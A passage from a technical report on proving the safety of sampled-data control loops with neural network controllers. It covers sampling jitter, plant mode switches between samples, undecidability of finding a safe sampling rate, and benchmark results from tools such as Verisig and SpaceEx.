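If a state variable changes at a speed of at most v during this window, its value at any moment in the window differs by at most ζv from its value at kT. The range of inputs to the network can therefore be up to 2ζv wider, with up to ζv added at each end.

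The plant x′ = u with the controller u = −x and a period of 0.5 seconds gives a simple check of the formula. If the state starts between −1 and 1 and the first sample is at time zero, the state is between −0.5 and 0.5 after half a second. If the second sample can come 0.05 seconds early or late, the network may receive anything between −0.55 and 0.55, because a state that started at 1 is still at 0.55 after 0.45 seconds. The range is 0.1 wider, which matches the formula for a maximum speed of 1. In the head-on aircraft encounter from the previous section, the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second, so a timing error of ±0.05 seconds would widen the range of separations by 130 feet, about a quarter of the 500-foot collision distance.

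A wider input range also makes the network harder to bound. A ReLU neuron whose input is always positive passes that input on unchanged, so a tool can represent it exactly. If the window extends that neuron's input range below zero, the tool has to approximate the neuron.

Varying sampling times also weaken the link between state and command. In the example, the sampling window closes at 0.55 seconds. If the state started at 1 and was sampled at 0.45 seconds, it is 0.495 when the window closes, and the command is −0.55. If it was sampled at 0.55 seconds, the state is 0.45 and the command is −0.45. A tool that stores only the range of states and the range of commands must also allow for a state of 0.495 with a command of −0.45, which never occurs from this starting point. To avoid such false combinations, the tool must treat the sampling time as another unknown and track its effect on both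 state and command.

The flowpipes also multiply, as they do when several slices touch a guard, because the new command can take effect in any slice that overlaps the window. With a 20 ms window and 2 ms slices, there are about ten possible continuations after one sample and a million after six, unless clustering merges them. Shorter slices usually make the flowpipe more accurate, but halving their length doubles the number of continuations at every sample.

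If the network chooses from a short list of commands, a wider input set is also more likely to contain inputs that lead to different commands, which adds more branches.

### Why the two extremes are not enough

Checking only the earliest and latest possible sampling times would save a great deal of work. For the thermostat, checking the longest interval is enough, because the temperature moves in only one direction between samples.

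*Tutorial on arbitrary and state-dependent sampling* (Fiter, Omran and colleagues, 2014) describes a linear loop that is stable with a constant sampling period of 1.5 seconds (spectral radius 0.56) or 3 seconds (0.63), but unstable with a constant period of 2.1 seconds (1.07). Alternating between 1.5 and 3 seconds also makes the loop unstable, and the state then grows by about 20% every two samples.

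Irregular sampling can even stabilise the same loop. Fiter and colleagues show that it is unstable at constant periods of 2.1 and 4 seconds but stable when these two intervals alternate. The loop is unusual because it would be unstable with continuous feedback and depends on the delay that sampling introduces. Even so, the example shows that a general method cannot test only the ends of a range of sampling intervals.

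The problem also affects the inputs to a neural network. Suppose a sensor measures a 50 Hz vibration, which repeats every 20 ms, and the sampling window is 20 ms long. Samples at the start and end of the window then give the same reading. If that reading is at the vibration's peak, a sample halfway through the window is at its trough, and the network may respond with a completely different command.

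Adding more test points helps find failures, but it is not a proof without a bound on what can happen between those points.

### Searching for a safe sampling rate

Short sampling intervals often help, but Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin (2002) prove in *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether there is a sampling rate at which it can be kept safe. Their result holds even for timed automata, which are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks. All the clocks run at the same speed, and a jump can reset a clock only to zero.

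In this problem, a controller observes the automaton once every β time units and chooses the automaton's next jump. The task is to decide whether some positive rational β and some rule for choosing jumps will keep the automaton out of a given set of unsafe states. If β is known in advance, an algorithm can solve the problem, even for the larger class of rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies between constant limits. If β is unknown, the problem is undecidable, even when there are no jumps to choose and only β is free.

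The proof uses the same two-counter machine as Schilling and Zimmermann's proof. Cassez and colleagues represent each counter by the difference between two clocks. If the automaton takes a sample every 1/b time units, this difference is always a multiple of 1/b, and the clocks can represent counter values up to b, rounded down, so faster sampling allows larger values. If the machine eventually reaches a certain instruction, its counters stay below some finite bound until then, so a sufficiently fast rate lets the automaton simulate the machine up to that point. If the machine never reaches the instruction, the automaton cannot reach the corresponding state at any rate.

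This sketch is about whether some rate lets the automaton reach a state, while the control problem is about whether some rate avoids one. A natural fix is to treat a counter overflow as the unsafe event. A rate that avoids overflow exists only if the counters stay bounded, and no algorithm can decide that for every two-counter machine either.

Cassez and colleagues also construct a timed automaton that a controller can keep safe if it can act at any moment, but not if it samples at a fixed rate, however fast. On each pass round the automaton's loop, the controller has to wait in one mode for some positive time, and these waits add up on a clock that must not exceed 1. A controller that can act at any moment can make each wait half as long as the one before, so the total never reaches the limit. A controller with a fixed sampling interval β has to wait at least β on every pass, so it runs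 out of time after about 1/β passes. Hsu and Sastry's theorem does not apply because it concerns linear loops in which feedback keeps reducing the error, whereas nothing in this automaton reduces the accumulated waiting time.

*Robust Global Stabilizability by Means of Sampled-Data Control with Positive Sampling Rate* (Karafyllis and Kravaris, 2007) gives sufficient conditions for a nonlinear plant to have a controller that works with every sampling schedule whose intervals do not exceed some h. The method applies a constant command to move the state from one region to the next, until it reaches a region where an ordinary feedback rule can take over. The state must remain in each new region for at least a time r, so that sampling at intervals no longer than r cannot miss it. Karafyllis and Kravaris note that a single missed measurement does no harm if the hardware samples every second and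 the controller can tolerate two-second intervals.

The undecidability theorem concerns the search for a sampling rate, either alone or together with a controller. Checking a given controller under bounded jitter is a different problem because the nominal period and the largest timing error are known. The check has to cover every permitted sequence of sampling times, but it does not have to search through ever faster rates.

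For timed automata, this check is decidable if the controller has finitely many modes and the timing limits are rational numbers. One additional clock can measure the time since the last sample, with a guard that permits the next sample only between T − ε and T + ε. The result is another timed automaton, and Alur and Dill showed in 1994 how to decide which states such an automaton can reach. For neural network control systems, the check is undecidable even when the controller and plant run in lockstep.

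## Plants that change mode between samples

Even with a perfect clock, a controller can lose synchronisation with a plant that changes mode by itself, for example when a valve opens or a robot's foot touches the ground. The plant switches when its state reaches a guard, which can happen between samples. It then runs under a command meant for the previous mode until the next sample. The switching time also depends on the state, so at a given moment some states in a set may have jumped while others have not.

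### A heater with its own safety switch

Suppose the heater of the six-minute thermostat has a built-in safety switch that cuts the power when the room reaches 22 °C and restores it only after the controller has sent "off". The controller measures the temperature but not whether the switch is open. While the command is "on", the room temperature x follows x′ = 15 − 0.5x if the switch is closed and x′ = −0.5x if it is open.

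At one sample the command is "on", the switch is closed and the room is between 21.3 and 21.9 °C. The rule leaves the heater on, because all these temperatures are below 22 °C. A room that starts at x₀ reaches the guard after

t = 2 ln((30 − x₀)/8) hours.

A room at 21.9 °C reaches the guard in 1.5 minutes, and a room at 21.59 °C reaches it in exactly six minutes. Cooler rooms do not reach it before the next sample, so a tool has to split the set of temperatures at 21.59 °C and follow the two parts separately.

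| Starting temperature | Switch opens after | Temperature after six minutes | Switch after six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.30 °C | 10.1 min | 21.72 °C | closed |
| 21.59 °C | 6.0 min | 22.00 °C | just opening |
| 21.70 °C | 4.4 min | 21.71 °C | open |
| 21.90 °C | 1.5 min | 21.19 °C | open |

At the next sample, the tool has to pass two sets to the controller: rooms between 21.72 and 22 °C with the switch closed, and rooms between 21.19 and 22 °C with the switch open. The sets overlap, so a reading of 21.8 °C does not show whether the heater is working. In either case the temperature is below 22 °C, so the rule leaves the command at "on". Rooms with an open switch keep cooling, and because the controller never sends "off", the switch never closes again. The only room that avoids this is the one that reaches 22 °C exactly at the sample. All the others fall below 17 °C between 32 and 41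 minutes after the first sample.

A model that checks the guard only at the samples leads to the opposite conclusion. In that model, a room at 21.9 °C heats for the full six minutes and reaches 22.3 °C. The controller reads this and sends "off", which resets the switch, and the thermostat keeps working normally. Setting the switch to 22.5 °C would solve the real problem, since a room just below 22 °C at one sample can reach only 22.39 °C by the next.

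### How the cases multiply

If the set straddles a guard in every sampling interval, the number of parts can double each time, or quadruple if the controller might also send either of two commands to each part.

Crossings close to a sample are especially difficult to analyse. Both sets in the example extend to 22 °C, where the controller's rule changes from "on" to "off". In an exact calculation this affects only that temperature, but an overapproximation adds a margin to the sets. If they extend to 22.01 °C, the tool has to consider all four combinations of an open or closed switch with an "on" or "off" command.

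Clustering the two parts would give one set from 21.19 to 22 °C with the switch in an unknown position. The tool would then have to analyse a room at 21.19 °C whose heater still works, although no room in the example is in that state when the sample is taken.

Several crossings can also fall within one interval. Suppose a ball hits the floor at 1 m/s and keeps half its speed at every bounce. Its next flight lasts 0.102 seconds, the one after that 0.051 seconds, and so on. In this model, infinitely many bounces occur within 0.204 seconds of the first impact. A tool that follows each bounce separately would never reach a sample due after that time. Verification methods commonly assume that such runs, called Zeno runs, do not occur.

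### Keeping the guards in the plant

In the definition behind Verisig, Ivanov and colleagues allow the plant to change mode between samples. They model the plant as a full hybrid automaton and combine it with the automaton that represents the network. Global time pauses while the network computes its output, which amounts to assuming that the computation takes no time. When time resumes, the plant can jump as often as its guards allow before the next sample. The flowpipe tool Flow* then has to split the sets, as for any hybrid automaton. The measurement may depend on the mode as well as the continuous variables, so the model could include a sensor on the heater's switch.

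Verisig's two original experiments hardly test its ability to handle mode changes between samples. Mountain Car changes mode at the limits of its position and speed, but the car moves in discrete steps, so the mode cannot change between them. The mode changes still slow verification. The proofs took longest for starting positions near either end of the range, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to branching when the car reaches its leftmost allowed position.

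In the other experiment, a quadrotor follows a planned path whose velocity changes at scheduled times. The network chooses one of eight commands at each of 30 steps, so the branching comes from the controller. For each of 16 starting squares, Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 m of the plan. Each proof took 11 to 59 minutes.

A later study by some of the same researchers includes the delay between a mode change and the controller's response. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, verified a model of a small racing car that senses the walls with a laser scanner. Each mode is a type of track segment: a straight, or a left or right turn of 90 or 120 degrees. The car's equations of motion are the same in every mode, but the positions of the walls change. The mode changes as soon as the car leaves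 a segment.

The car has separate networks for steering and for predicting the current mode. The prediction can be wrong because a sharp turn looks like a straight when the corner is beyond the scanner's range. The proofs therefore cover the complete controller, including when it steers for the wrong kind of segment.

For each segment, Ivanov and colleagues define an entry region and an exit region. They prove that the car gets safely from one to the other, and that every exit region fits inside the entry region of every possible next segment. These proofs cover any sequence of segments. They also have to rule out Zeno runs, which they do by noting that the car needs some minimum time to drive through a segment.

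The controller runs ten times a second and the car's top speed is 2.4 m/s, so the car can be almost a quarter of a metre into a new segment before the controller can respond. Ivanov and colleagues allow for this delay by extending the entry region 0.25 m along the track. They keep the computed sets small by cutting the region into pieces 0.005 m wide in each direction. The extension raises the number of proofs per turn from 20 to 1,000, because each of the original 20 strips must be cut into 50 pieces along the track.

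The individual proofs also become harder. For the 90-degree right turn, the average number of branches rises from 2.3 to 8.2 and the average time from 2.2 to 5.8 hours. Multiplying the average times by the number of proofs gives about 36,500 hours of computing for the four turns with a delay of at most a tenth of a second, about 175 times the 208 hours without the delay. Some proofs had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

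### Letting the mode change only at samples

Jiang removes the guards and mode invariants from the plant, leaving a list of differential equations. At each sample, the network selects which one applies until the next. The network receives the temperature and the current mode, which is never out of date in the model because it is always the one the network selected last. Jiang found no suitable benchmarks for such systems and created two, a thermostat and a nuclear reactor, by training networks to imitate hybrid automata.

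Jiang simulates the thermostat from starting temperatures between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, calling the network every 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 time units. The temperature stays within limits at 0.1 but leaves the safe range at 0.5, because the network switches the heater too late after the room passes a threshold. The thesis gives only the product Kρ = 15, so this report uses K = 0.5 and ρ = 30, which match it. With these values, if the room is just above 18 °C when the network leaves the heater off, it cools to 17.56 °C by the next call at an interval of 0.05, to 17.12 °C at 0.1 and to 14.0 °C at 0.5.

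Jiang's flowpipes cover every moment between samples, but only under the equation the network has selected. The plant cannot change mode by itself, so the model cannot represent the heater's safety switch. Removing the jumps also removes their resets. This matters for the reactor, whose two cooling rods must each rest for 20 time units after use. In the original automaton, withdrawing a rod resets its timer to zero. Jiang shows the results for only one timer because the other behaves identically, which is consistent with a model without resets.

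The analysis also loses precision at the samples. Suppose the thermostat's heater is off and the room is between 17.8 and 18.6 °C. If a tool splits this range at 18 °C, where the rule switches the heater on, the lowest temperature six minutes later is 17.12 °C. Jiang's algorithm instead carries the whole range forward under both equations, so it includes a case in which the heater stays off and the room cools from 17.8 to 16.93 °C. This causes a false alarm at the lower limit, where Jiang's own thermostat analysis also failed.

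Jiang computes the network's output sets exactly, and each one comes with constraints that identify the inputs leading to it. The algorithm uses the outputs to choose the equations but does not use the constraints to split the set of states, although they provide the information needed to do so.

In the reactor, this loss of precision makes the result useless. Without a rod, the temperature follows x′ = 0.1x − 50. The controller should insert a rod at 550 °C, and the temperature must stay between 500 and 560 °C. The initial temperature is between 510 and 520 °C. Starting from 520 °C, the reactor reaches 550 °C after 9.2 time units; starting from 510 °C, it takes 16.1. The network runs once per time unit, so the first run after any crossing is at time 10. The possible temperatures then range from 527 to 554 °C, and the controller should insert a rod only if the temperature is at least 550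 °C.

Jiang's algorithm follows the entire set with no rod and with each of the two rods. The hottest reactors without a rod pass 560 °C by time 11. The coolest reactors with the stronger rod, which follow x′ = 0.1x − 60, fall below 500 °C shortly after time 13. Neither happens in the simulated runs, which stay safe. The number of branches rises from 3 to 38 within six steps, and the analysis ends without determining whether the system is safe.

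Encoding the modes as numbers adds to the branching. The network outputs a single number, which the last layer rounds to 50 for no rod, 56 for the weaker rod or 60 for the stronger one, with 0 reserved for a shutdown. Before rounding, a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its inputs, so if it gives 50 at one temperature and 60 at another, with its other inputs unchanged, it must give 56 somewhere in between, even if the weaker rod is still resting. Jiang's algorithm therefore includes every mode between the lowest and the highest output.

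Schilling and Zimmermann also keep the mode fixed for a whole control period, but the plant selects it. In their multi-mode linear maps, the current mode's linear formula gives the next state, and guards then determine the next mode from the new state and the command. Exactly one guard must hold, so the next mode is unique. If a violation exists, a search eventually finds it.

Schilling and Zimmermann use these restrictions to make the plant deterministic, since an ordinary hybrid automaton may delay a jump or have several available. The model suits plants in which software changes the mode on the same clock as the controller, but not the heater's safety switch, where checking the guard only at samples gave the wrong verdict.

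### Replacing guards with timed jumps

Finding the part of a set that has crossed a guard is easy when the only variable is a temperature. With many variables, the guard is a surface, and a tool has to intersect it with each flowpipe slice that touches it and often enclose the resulting pieces in a convex hull. Bak, Bogomolov and Althoff (2017), in *Time-triggered conversion of guards for reachability analysis of hybrid automata*, identify the computation these operations require as a fundamental challenge for systems with many variables. They avoid these operations by converting jumps that depend on the state into jumps that depend on time.

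Timed jumps are easier because all states share the same clock. Forets and colleagues describe a tool that works out the first and last moments at which a jump can occur, applies the jump to the flowpipe slices between them, and stops following the old mode when its invariant expires. The tool does not need to compare the slices with a surface in the state space. Forets and colleagues add that the conversion works only under some assumptions and produces a system with uncertain timing.

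For the heater, a simple conversion replaces the guard at 22 °C with a jump that may happen at any time between 1.5 and 10.1 minutes, which covers every starting temperature from 21.3 to 21.9 °C. The converted model includes all real runs, but also runs in which a room that starts at 21.3 °C loses its heating after 1.5 minutes, or one that starts at 21.9 °C keeps it for ten minutes. The computed range after six minutes is 20.62 to 22.30 °C, but the true range is 21.19 to 22 °C. Smaller starting sets reduce the excess. For rooms that start between 21.8 and 21.9 °C, the jump must happen between 1.5 and 3 minutes, and the computed range is 21.09 to 21.55 °C, compared with a true range of 21.19 to 21.45 °C.

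Bak and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by also scaling the dynamics, which means slowing the motion down as the state approaches the guard. For the heater, this could mean multiplying the rate of change by the distance to 22 °C:

x′ = (15 − 0.5x)(22 − x).

Each room still passes through the same temperatures in the same order, but all rooms now gather just below 22 °C. After one unit of the new time, every room that started between 21.3 and 21.9 °C is within 0.012 °C of the guard, so a single timed jump can take them all across it with little error. Bak and colleagues prove that the error can be made as small as desired, and use the method to analyse a drivetrain model with up to 51 dimensions.

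Their method is for hybrid automata in general, but it is harder to apply with a sampled controller because the slowed-down time no longer matches the controller's clock. The tool has to keep real time as an additional variable to determine when the next sample is due. When the rooms have all reached the guard, this variable ranges from about 1.5 to 10 minutes, so some rooms arrive before the next sample and others after it. The tool still has to separate them, but it can now do so by comparing clock values.

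The switching device may also check its guard only at certain times. *From Simulation Models to Hybrid Automata Using Urgency and Relaxation* shows how to model this delay. Simulation models usually treat jumps as urgent, meaning that they happen as soon as the guard is true, which no physical device can achieve exactly. The relaxed model checks guards at discrete times, allows for measurement errors, and can be translated into an ordinary hybrid automaton. If the heater's switch checked the temperature once a second, the room could warm by another 0.001 °C before the switch opened. Sufficiently fast and precise hardware can implement the relaxed model safely, and overapproximation can prove its safety, which is not possible for hybrid automata in general.

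### Neural controllers in 2026

Two methods from 2026 avoid state-dependent crossings between samples. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* follows the plant continuously between samples, but under a single differential equation. *BernBRS* (2026) includes a case study called "A Hybrid Dynamical Control System", in which the plant changes from step to step:

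xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜ clip(π(xₜ), −1, 1) + cₜ.

Here π is the neural controller, and the clip function limits its command to between −1 and 1. The matrices Aₜ and Bₜ and the offset cₜ depend on the step number t but not on the state. They could come from approximating a nonlinear plant with a different linear formula at each point along a planned path.

Because the order of the formulas is known in advance, *BernBRS* can merge several steps of the controller and plant into one network. Extra neurons carry the state from layer to layer, and the merged network reproduces the loop exactly on the chosen range of inputs. The method then works backwards from a target set to find the initial states that lead to it. If the formula depended on which side of a guard the state was on, this merge would not work without changes, because two initial states could need different matrices at the same step.

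## Modelling uncertain timing as a hybrid automaton

The jumps in the previous section came from the plant, but a hybrid automaton can also describe a controller with uncertain timing. Each reading or command becomes a jump that may happen at any moment within a time window. Gaukler and Ulbrich published such a model in May 2019 as a benchmark for verification tools, with a set of example systems.

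### The parts of the model

The plant follows x′ = f(x, u, d) and its sensors measure y = g(x, d), where d is a bounded disturbance. The controller has a state z of its own, such as the running sum of past errors in a PID controller. It updates z once per period and derives the command from it:

zₖ₊₁ = F(zₖ, yₖ), uₖ = G(zₖ).

The command uₖ uses no reading later than yₖ₋₁, so the controller has almost a full period to compute it.

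With perfect timing, the sensors take the readings yₖ and the actuators apply the commands uₖ at the same moment, kT. In the model, each device acts at kT + δ. The timing error δ can change every period and take any value between limits a and b, which differ from device to device.

All the devices share a clock variable τ, which rises from −T/2 to T/2 at the speed of real time and then jumps back to −T/2. Its value is the time relative to the nearest nominal sampling moment, negative before it and positive after. The jump happens halfway between two nominal moments, and at that instant the controller computes its new state from the stored readings.

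Each sensor and actuator is modelled as an automaton with two modes, "wait" and "done". In "wait" it holds its old value. The guard for the jump to "done" is a ≤ τ ≤ b. On this jump, a sensor stores the current measurement, and an actuator passes the latest command to the plant. The mode invariant of "wait" is τ ≤ b, so the device must jump no later than τ = b. When the clock jumps back, every device returns to "wait". Gaukler and Ulbrich give these jumps a common label, which forces them to happen together.

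The clock's jump also separates the cycles, and every reading and command must occur within its own cycle. Without this restriction, a sensor could take its next reading before the controller had used the previous one, and the model would need extra memory to hold both. The restriction requires every timing error to be smaller than half a period. The errors are jitter rather than drift, because every device measures its window on the same clock, which is never late.

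### Why the jumps are optional

While τ is between a and b, the guard and the invariant both hold, so the device may jump or let time pass. The automaton therefore has a run for every possible jump time in the window. Each device makes this choice afresh in every cycle, independently of the others. The runs include the alternating sequences of early and late samples that destabilised some of the loops described earlier.

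Urgent jumps would make every device act at the start of its window in every cycle. Gaukler and Ulbrich had this problem with their simulator, Pysim, which treats all jumps as urgent. They gave each device a variable r, which takes a new pseudo-random value between 0 and 1 in every cycle, and changed the guard to τ ≥ a + r(b − a). Each simulation therefore covers only one of the timing sequences that the automaton with optional jumps allows.

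### One cycle, step by step

One of the benchmark's examples exists only for debugging. Its plant is a timer, so the measurement is the current time, and the controller passes each reading on as its next command. Every command is therefore the time at which the sensor took the reading. If the period is 1 second, the sensor's window runs from 0.2 seconds before the nominal moment to 0.3 seconds after it, and the actuator's from 0.4 seconds before to 0.1 seconds after. A reading and the resulting command could go through these steps:

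1. At 0.5 seconds, the clock jumps back and both devices start to wait.
2. The sensor may take its reading at any time from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds. Suppose it does so at 1.2 seconds and stores the value 1.2.
3. At 1.5 seconds, the clock jumps back again. The controller computes the command 1.2, but the plant still receives the old command.
4. The actuator may act at any time from 1.6 to 2.1 seconds. Suppose it does so at 1.7 seconds. The plant now receives the command 1.2.
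5. The actuator replaces this command in the next cycle, between 2.6 and 3.1 seconds.

With perfect timing, the sensor reading used for the current command would always be between 1 and 2 seconds old. These windows allow it to be as little as 0.3 seconds old, if the sensor reads at 1.3 seconds and the actuator acts at 1.6 seconds. It can also be 2.3 seconds old, if the sensor reads at 0.8 seconds and the command stays in force until 3.1 seconds.

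The two windows overlap, so the sensor can take its second reading before or after the actuator acts. The order makes no difference to a timer, because commands do not affect it. In an ordinary control loop, the order determines whether the reading already reflects the new command.

### Counting variables and orders

If the plant and the controller have one state variable each, the model needs four continuous variables besides the clock: the two states, the stored reading and the command in force. In the largest example, the controller regulates how fast a quadcopter rotates about its three axes. This model has 16 variables besides the clock: three rotation rates, six controller variables, three stored readings and four propeller commands.

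The quadcopter's three sensors and four propellers produce seven timed events per period. All seven have the same window in the benchmark, so they can occur in any of 7! = 5,040 orders in one period, and in about 25 million combinations of orders over two. Gaukler (2023) points out in *Safety Verification of Real-Time Control Systems with Flexible Timing* that, in general, m actuators and p sensors allow up to (m + p)! orders per period.

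Each of the seven devices is either waiting or done, so all the orders pass through the same 128 combinations of modes. A tool can merge the sets that arrive in the same combination instead of following each order separately, though merging usually loses some precision. Many orders are also equivalent, because the order affects the quadcopter's motion only by determining which propellers have already received their new commands when each sensor takes its reading. The 5,040 orders therefore reduce to 1,066 distinct cases.

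Uneven timing also links the motions about the three axes, which a tool could analyse separately if the timing were perfect. To roll, the quadcopter raises the force of one propeller and lowers that of the opposite one by the same amount, so the total lift and the torque about the vertical axis stay the same. With timing errors of up to 0.1 ms, one propeller can react 0.2 ms before the other. During this time, the quadcopter has only half the intended roll torque and an unwanted torque about the vertical axis. In the benchmark's model, this unwanted torque is a twentieth of the intended roll torque.

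### What SpaceEx could prove

Gaukler and Ulbrich ask tools to prove practical stability, which means that all states reachable from a bounded initial set stay within finite bounds forever. A tool can prove this by extending the reachable set until further flowpipes and jumps add nothing new, which makes the set an inductive invariant. They also ask for exponential decay, and for tight bounds because a proof that a quadcopter stays within a few kilometres of its target is of little use. They measure tightness by the bloating factor K, the ratio of computed to simulated magnitudes described earlier, which is ideally 1.

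Most of the experiments used SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid automata that accepts models made of several connected automata. All the examples are linear and have no disturbance. Each run was limited to two hours.

| Example | Variables besides the clock | Timing variation | Result | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, one-dimensional plant | 4 | small | proved in 1 s | 1.010 |
| A2, same loop | 4 | negligible | proved in 1 s | 1.001 |
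| A3, same loop | 4 | medium | proved in 2 s | 1.059 |
| A4, same loop | 4 | large | software error | – |
| A5, two separate copies of A3 | 8 | medium | crash | – |
| B1, three-dimensional plant | 8 | large | proved in 16 s | 1.097 |
| C1, quadcopter, one axis | 5 | none | time ran out | – |
| C2, quadcopter, one axis | 5 | ±1% of the period | crash | – |
| D1, quadcopter, three axes | 16 | none | set kept growing | over 1,000 |
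| D2, quadcopter, three axes | 16 | ±1% of the period | crash | – |

The four successes are weaker than they look. Gaukler and Ulbrich chose the parameters of A1 so that SpaceEx could verify it. The plant in B1 is stable without control and its controller barely affects it, so mistimed commands can do little harm. The proofs also do not account for rounding errors inside SpaceEx.

The bloating factor is also incomplete because it compares only the largest values, which usually occur near the start in a loop that settles. The simulations of A3 settle about as fast as those of A1, but the computed set for A3 shrinks much more slowly, even though its factor is only 1.059. However, random simulations may miss the most extreme runs, so part of the factor's excess over 1 may come from the simulations and not from SpaceEx.

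C1 and D1 have perfect timing, so their stability can be checked without a reachability tool. Each period of C1 multiplies the state by a fixed matrix whose largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of about 0.78, so the loop is stable. D1 splits into three loops with almost the same eigenvalues. SpaceEx nevertheless failed on both. C1 has fewer variables than B1, so the number of variables alone cannot explain the failures. Gaukler and Ulbrich suggest that the kind of motion also matters, for example whether the state oscillates or simply decays.

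Four of the six failures were software errors, which makes them hard to interpret. A4 and A5 failed in the library that SpaceEx uses to solve linear optimisation problems, and newer versions of the library may have fixed the fault behind A5. C2 and D2 ended with memory errors of unknown cause. The other two failures, C1 and D1, both had perfect timing. The experiments therefore don't clearly show that uncertain timing made the analysis fail in any case, although K rises with the timing variation from A2 to A1 to A3.

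Gaukler and Ulbrich tested the other tools much more briefly, and only on the one-dimensional loop. Flow* can analyse only a limited time span. On A2, its set after 10 time units was already five times as large as the set SpaceEx had computed for all time, though better settings might have helped. HyCreate returned a set that never included the clock's jump back, and simulated runs left this set, so either HyCreate or the program that translated the model contained an error. The stable version of Hylaa did not support jumps that change a variable. Gaukler and Ulbrich left out CORA because they mistakenly believed it could not handle optional jumps.

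### Later attempts on the benchmark

Gaukler's thesis repeats the SpaceEx experiments with the best settings found by trial, which included no clustering at jumps. A1 and A3 passed again, and A4, A5 and all four quadcopter examples failed again. The computed sets for A4 and C2 grew without limit this time, which was more informative than the earlier results. The thesis also proves C2 and D2 stable by a different method, based on Lyapunov functions, so the growth in C2 came entirely from the analysis. The cause of the growth in A4 is still unknown, although simulations show no sign of instability. Gaukler obtained no useful results from Flow* and Hylaa, and did not extend the experiments to other tools such as CORA.

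The thesis attributes the growth mainly to the wrapping effect, in which a tool repeatedly encloses a set in a simpler shape and each enclosure adds to the error of the last. Suppose each step rotates a system's state by 45 degrees and moves it 10% closer to zero. A tool that stores only upright squares has to enclose each rotated square in a new upright one, which is 1.41 times as wide. The stored square therefore gets 27% wider per step (0.9 × 1.41 = 1.27), although every state moves towards zero.

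Sampled control loops are especially prone to this effect. Every 10 ms, the three-axis quadcopter has seven timed events and one controller update, which amounts to 800 jumps per second. The state has very little time to settle between jumps, so the motion of the plant cannot make up for the error that each jump adds.

Sampling also makes the sets almost flat, because just after a sensor takes a reading, the stored value nearly equals the value in the plant and the set of possible pairs is close to a line. Gaukler considers this a probable cause of the error in A5, since calculations with nearly flat sets are sensitive to rounding.

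With perfect timing, a tool could avoid the approximation at the jumps. If a jump happens at a known moment, the tool multiplies the set of possible states by a matrix, which it can do exactly if the set has flat sides. SpaceEx has an option for this, but the analysis failed with a numerical error when the option was on. If the jump can happen at any moment in a window, the set has curved sides, and the tool has to enclose it in a simpler set.

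Gaukler had already tried simplified versions of C1 with perfect timing in *Analysis of Real-Time Control Systems using First-Order Continuization* (2020). In one version, only the part of the controller that sums past errors is sampled, every 3 ms, and the set SpaceEx computed grew without limit. In another, with a 1 ms period and a digital filter that smooths the rest of the controller's response, SpaceEx did not finish within ten hours. Both became easy after Gaukler replaced the sampled controller with a continuous one plus a bounded error, but the experiments did not include uncertain timing.

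Other work models irregular timing differently. Forets and colleagues compute reachable sets for uncertain jump times and test their algorithm on an electro-mechanical brake. Schwarzmann and Lunze limit the jitter from one sample to the next, but do not give each sensor and actuator its own timing window.

### When the controller is a neural network

The functions F and G do not have to be linear, so a neural network can be added to the model without changing the clock or the devices. A network without memory can replace F, in which case z is its latest output. In the benchmark's linear examples, the controller update at the clock's jump multiplies a set by a matrix. With a network, the tool must instead enclose all the outputs the network can produce for the stored readings.

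This happens at a known instant, even though the readings do not, so the tool can use the same methods as for lockstep sampling. The tool should enclose all the commands together. Gaukler and Ulbrich's implementation evaluates G separately whenever an actuator acts, which is harmless when G is a linear formula. If G were a network, a quadcopter would need four separate enclosures, and the tool could lose the link between the propeller commands.

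The rest of the period is harder to analyse than in the lockstep case. Methods such as the one in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* can hold the command constant for the whole control interval, but in Gaukler and Ulbrich's model the old command stays in force until the actuator switches, at an unknown time. The tool has to track both the old and the new command, and how they relate to the plant's state, and let each actuator switch at any time in its window.

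The network may also receive combinations of readings that never occur at one instant. Suppose a car is braking at 5 m/s² and its distance sensor takes a reading 0.1 seconds after its speed sensor. The speed reading is then 0.5 m/s higher than the car's speed at the moment of the distance reading. A proof has to cover the network's response to such pairs, even if the network was trained only on readings taken together. Ma and colleagues avoid this complication in their stability proofs for irregularly sampled neural controllers because, in their model, the whole state is measured at the same tick of a discrete clock.

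Variation in the network's computing time need not affect the plant, as in Clavière and colleagues' model, because the computation can happen at any time between the last reading and the first resulting command. The timer example leaves at least 0.3 seconds for it, and the quadcopter with ±1% timing leaves 9.8 ms.

If the actuator instead applies each command as soon as it is ready, the computing time determines the actuator's window. With a period of 100 ms, a reading taken exactly at the nominal moment and a computing time of 70 to 95 ms, the command arrives 5 to 30 ms before its own nominal moment. Computations shorter than 50 ms would not fit the model, because the command would arrive before the barrier. The actuator would have to hold it until the next cycle begins.

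## Computing reachable states when samples fall in a time window

General-purpose tools such as SpaceEx treat a sample in a time window like any other jump of a hybrid automaton. Forets and colleagues designed an algorithm for jumps that depend only on a clock. With it, a tool can find each window before computing any set of states.

### One flowpipe per sample

The algorithm handles linear plants, x′ = Ax + Bu, where u can take any value in a known set. It advances in time steps of length δ, and each step produces one slice of the flowpipe. For every sample, it performs five operations:

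1. Use the clock to find the first and last slices in which the jump may happen.
2. Compute the flowpipe up to the end of this window. Each slice follows from the previous one by X(k) = ΦX(k − 1) ⊕ V. Here Φ = e^(Aδ), V covers the effect of u during one step, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other.
3. Cluster the slices in the window into one set.
4. Apply the jump's reset, which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.
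5. Start a new flowpipe from the result.

Any method for computing flowpipes can carry out the second operation. Each jump subtracts exactly one period from the clock instead of resetting it to zero. After a late sample, the clock therefore starts slightly above zero, and the next window opens sooner by the same amount. This keeps the timing errors as jitter, whereas resetting the clock to zero would let them accumulate as drift.

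### Two jumps by hand

Forets and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a single variable that starts at 10 and follows x′ = −x. Each jump doubles x. The period is 1, and each jump can come up to 0.1 early or late.

The first jump happens between times 0.9 and 1.1. By then x has fallen to between 10e^(−1.1) = 3.329 and 10e^(−0.9) = 4.066, so doubling gives a range from 6.657 to 8.131.

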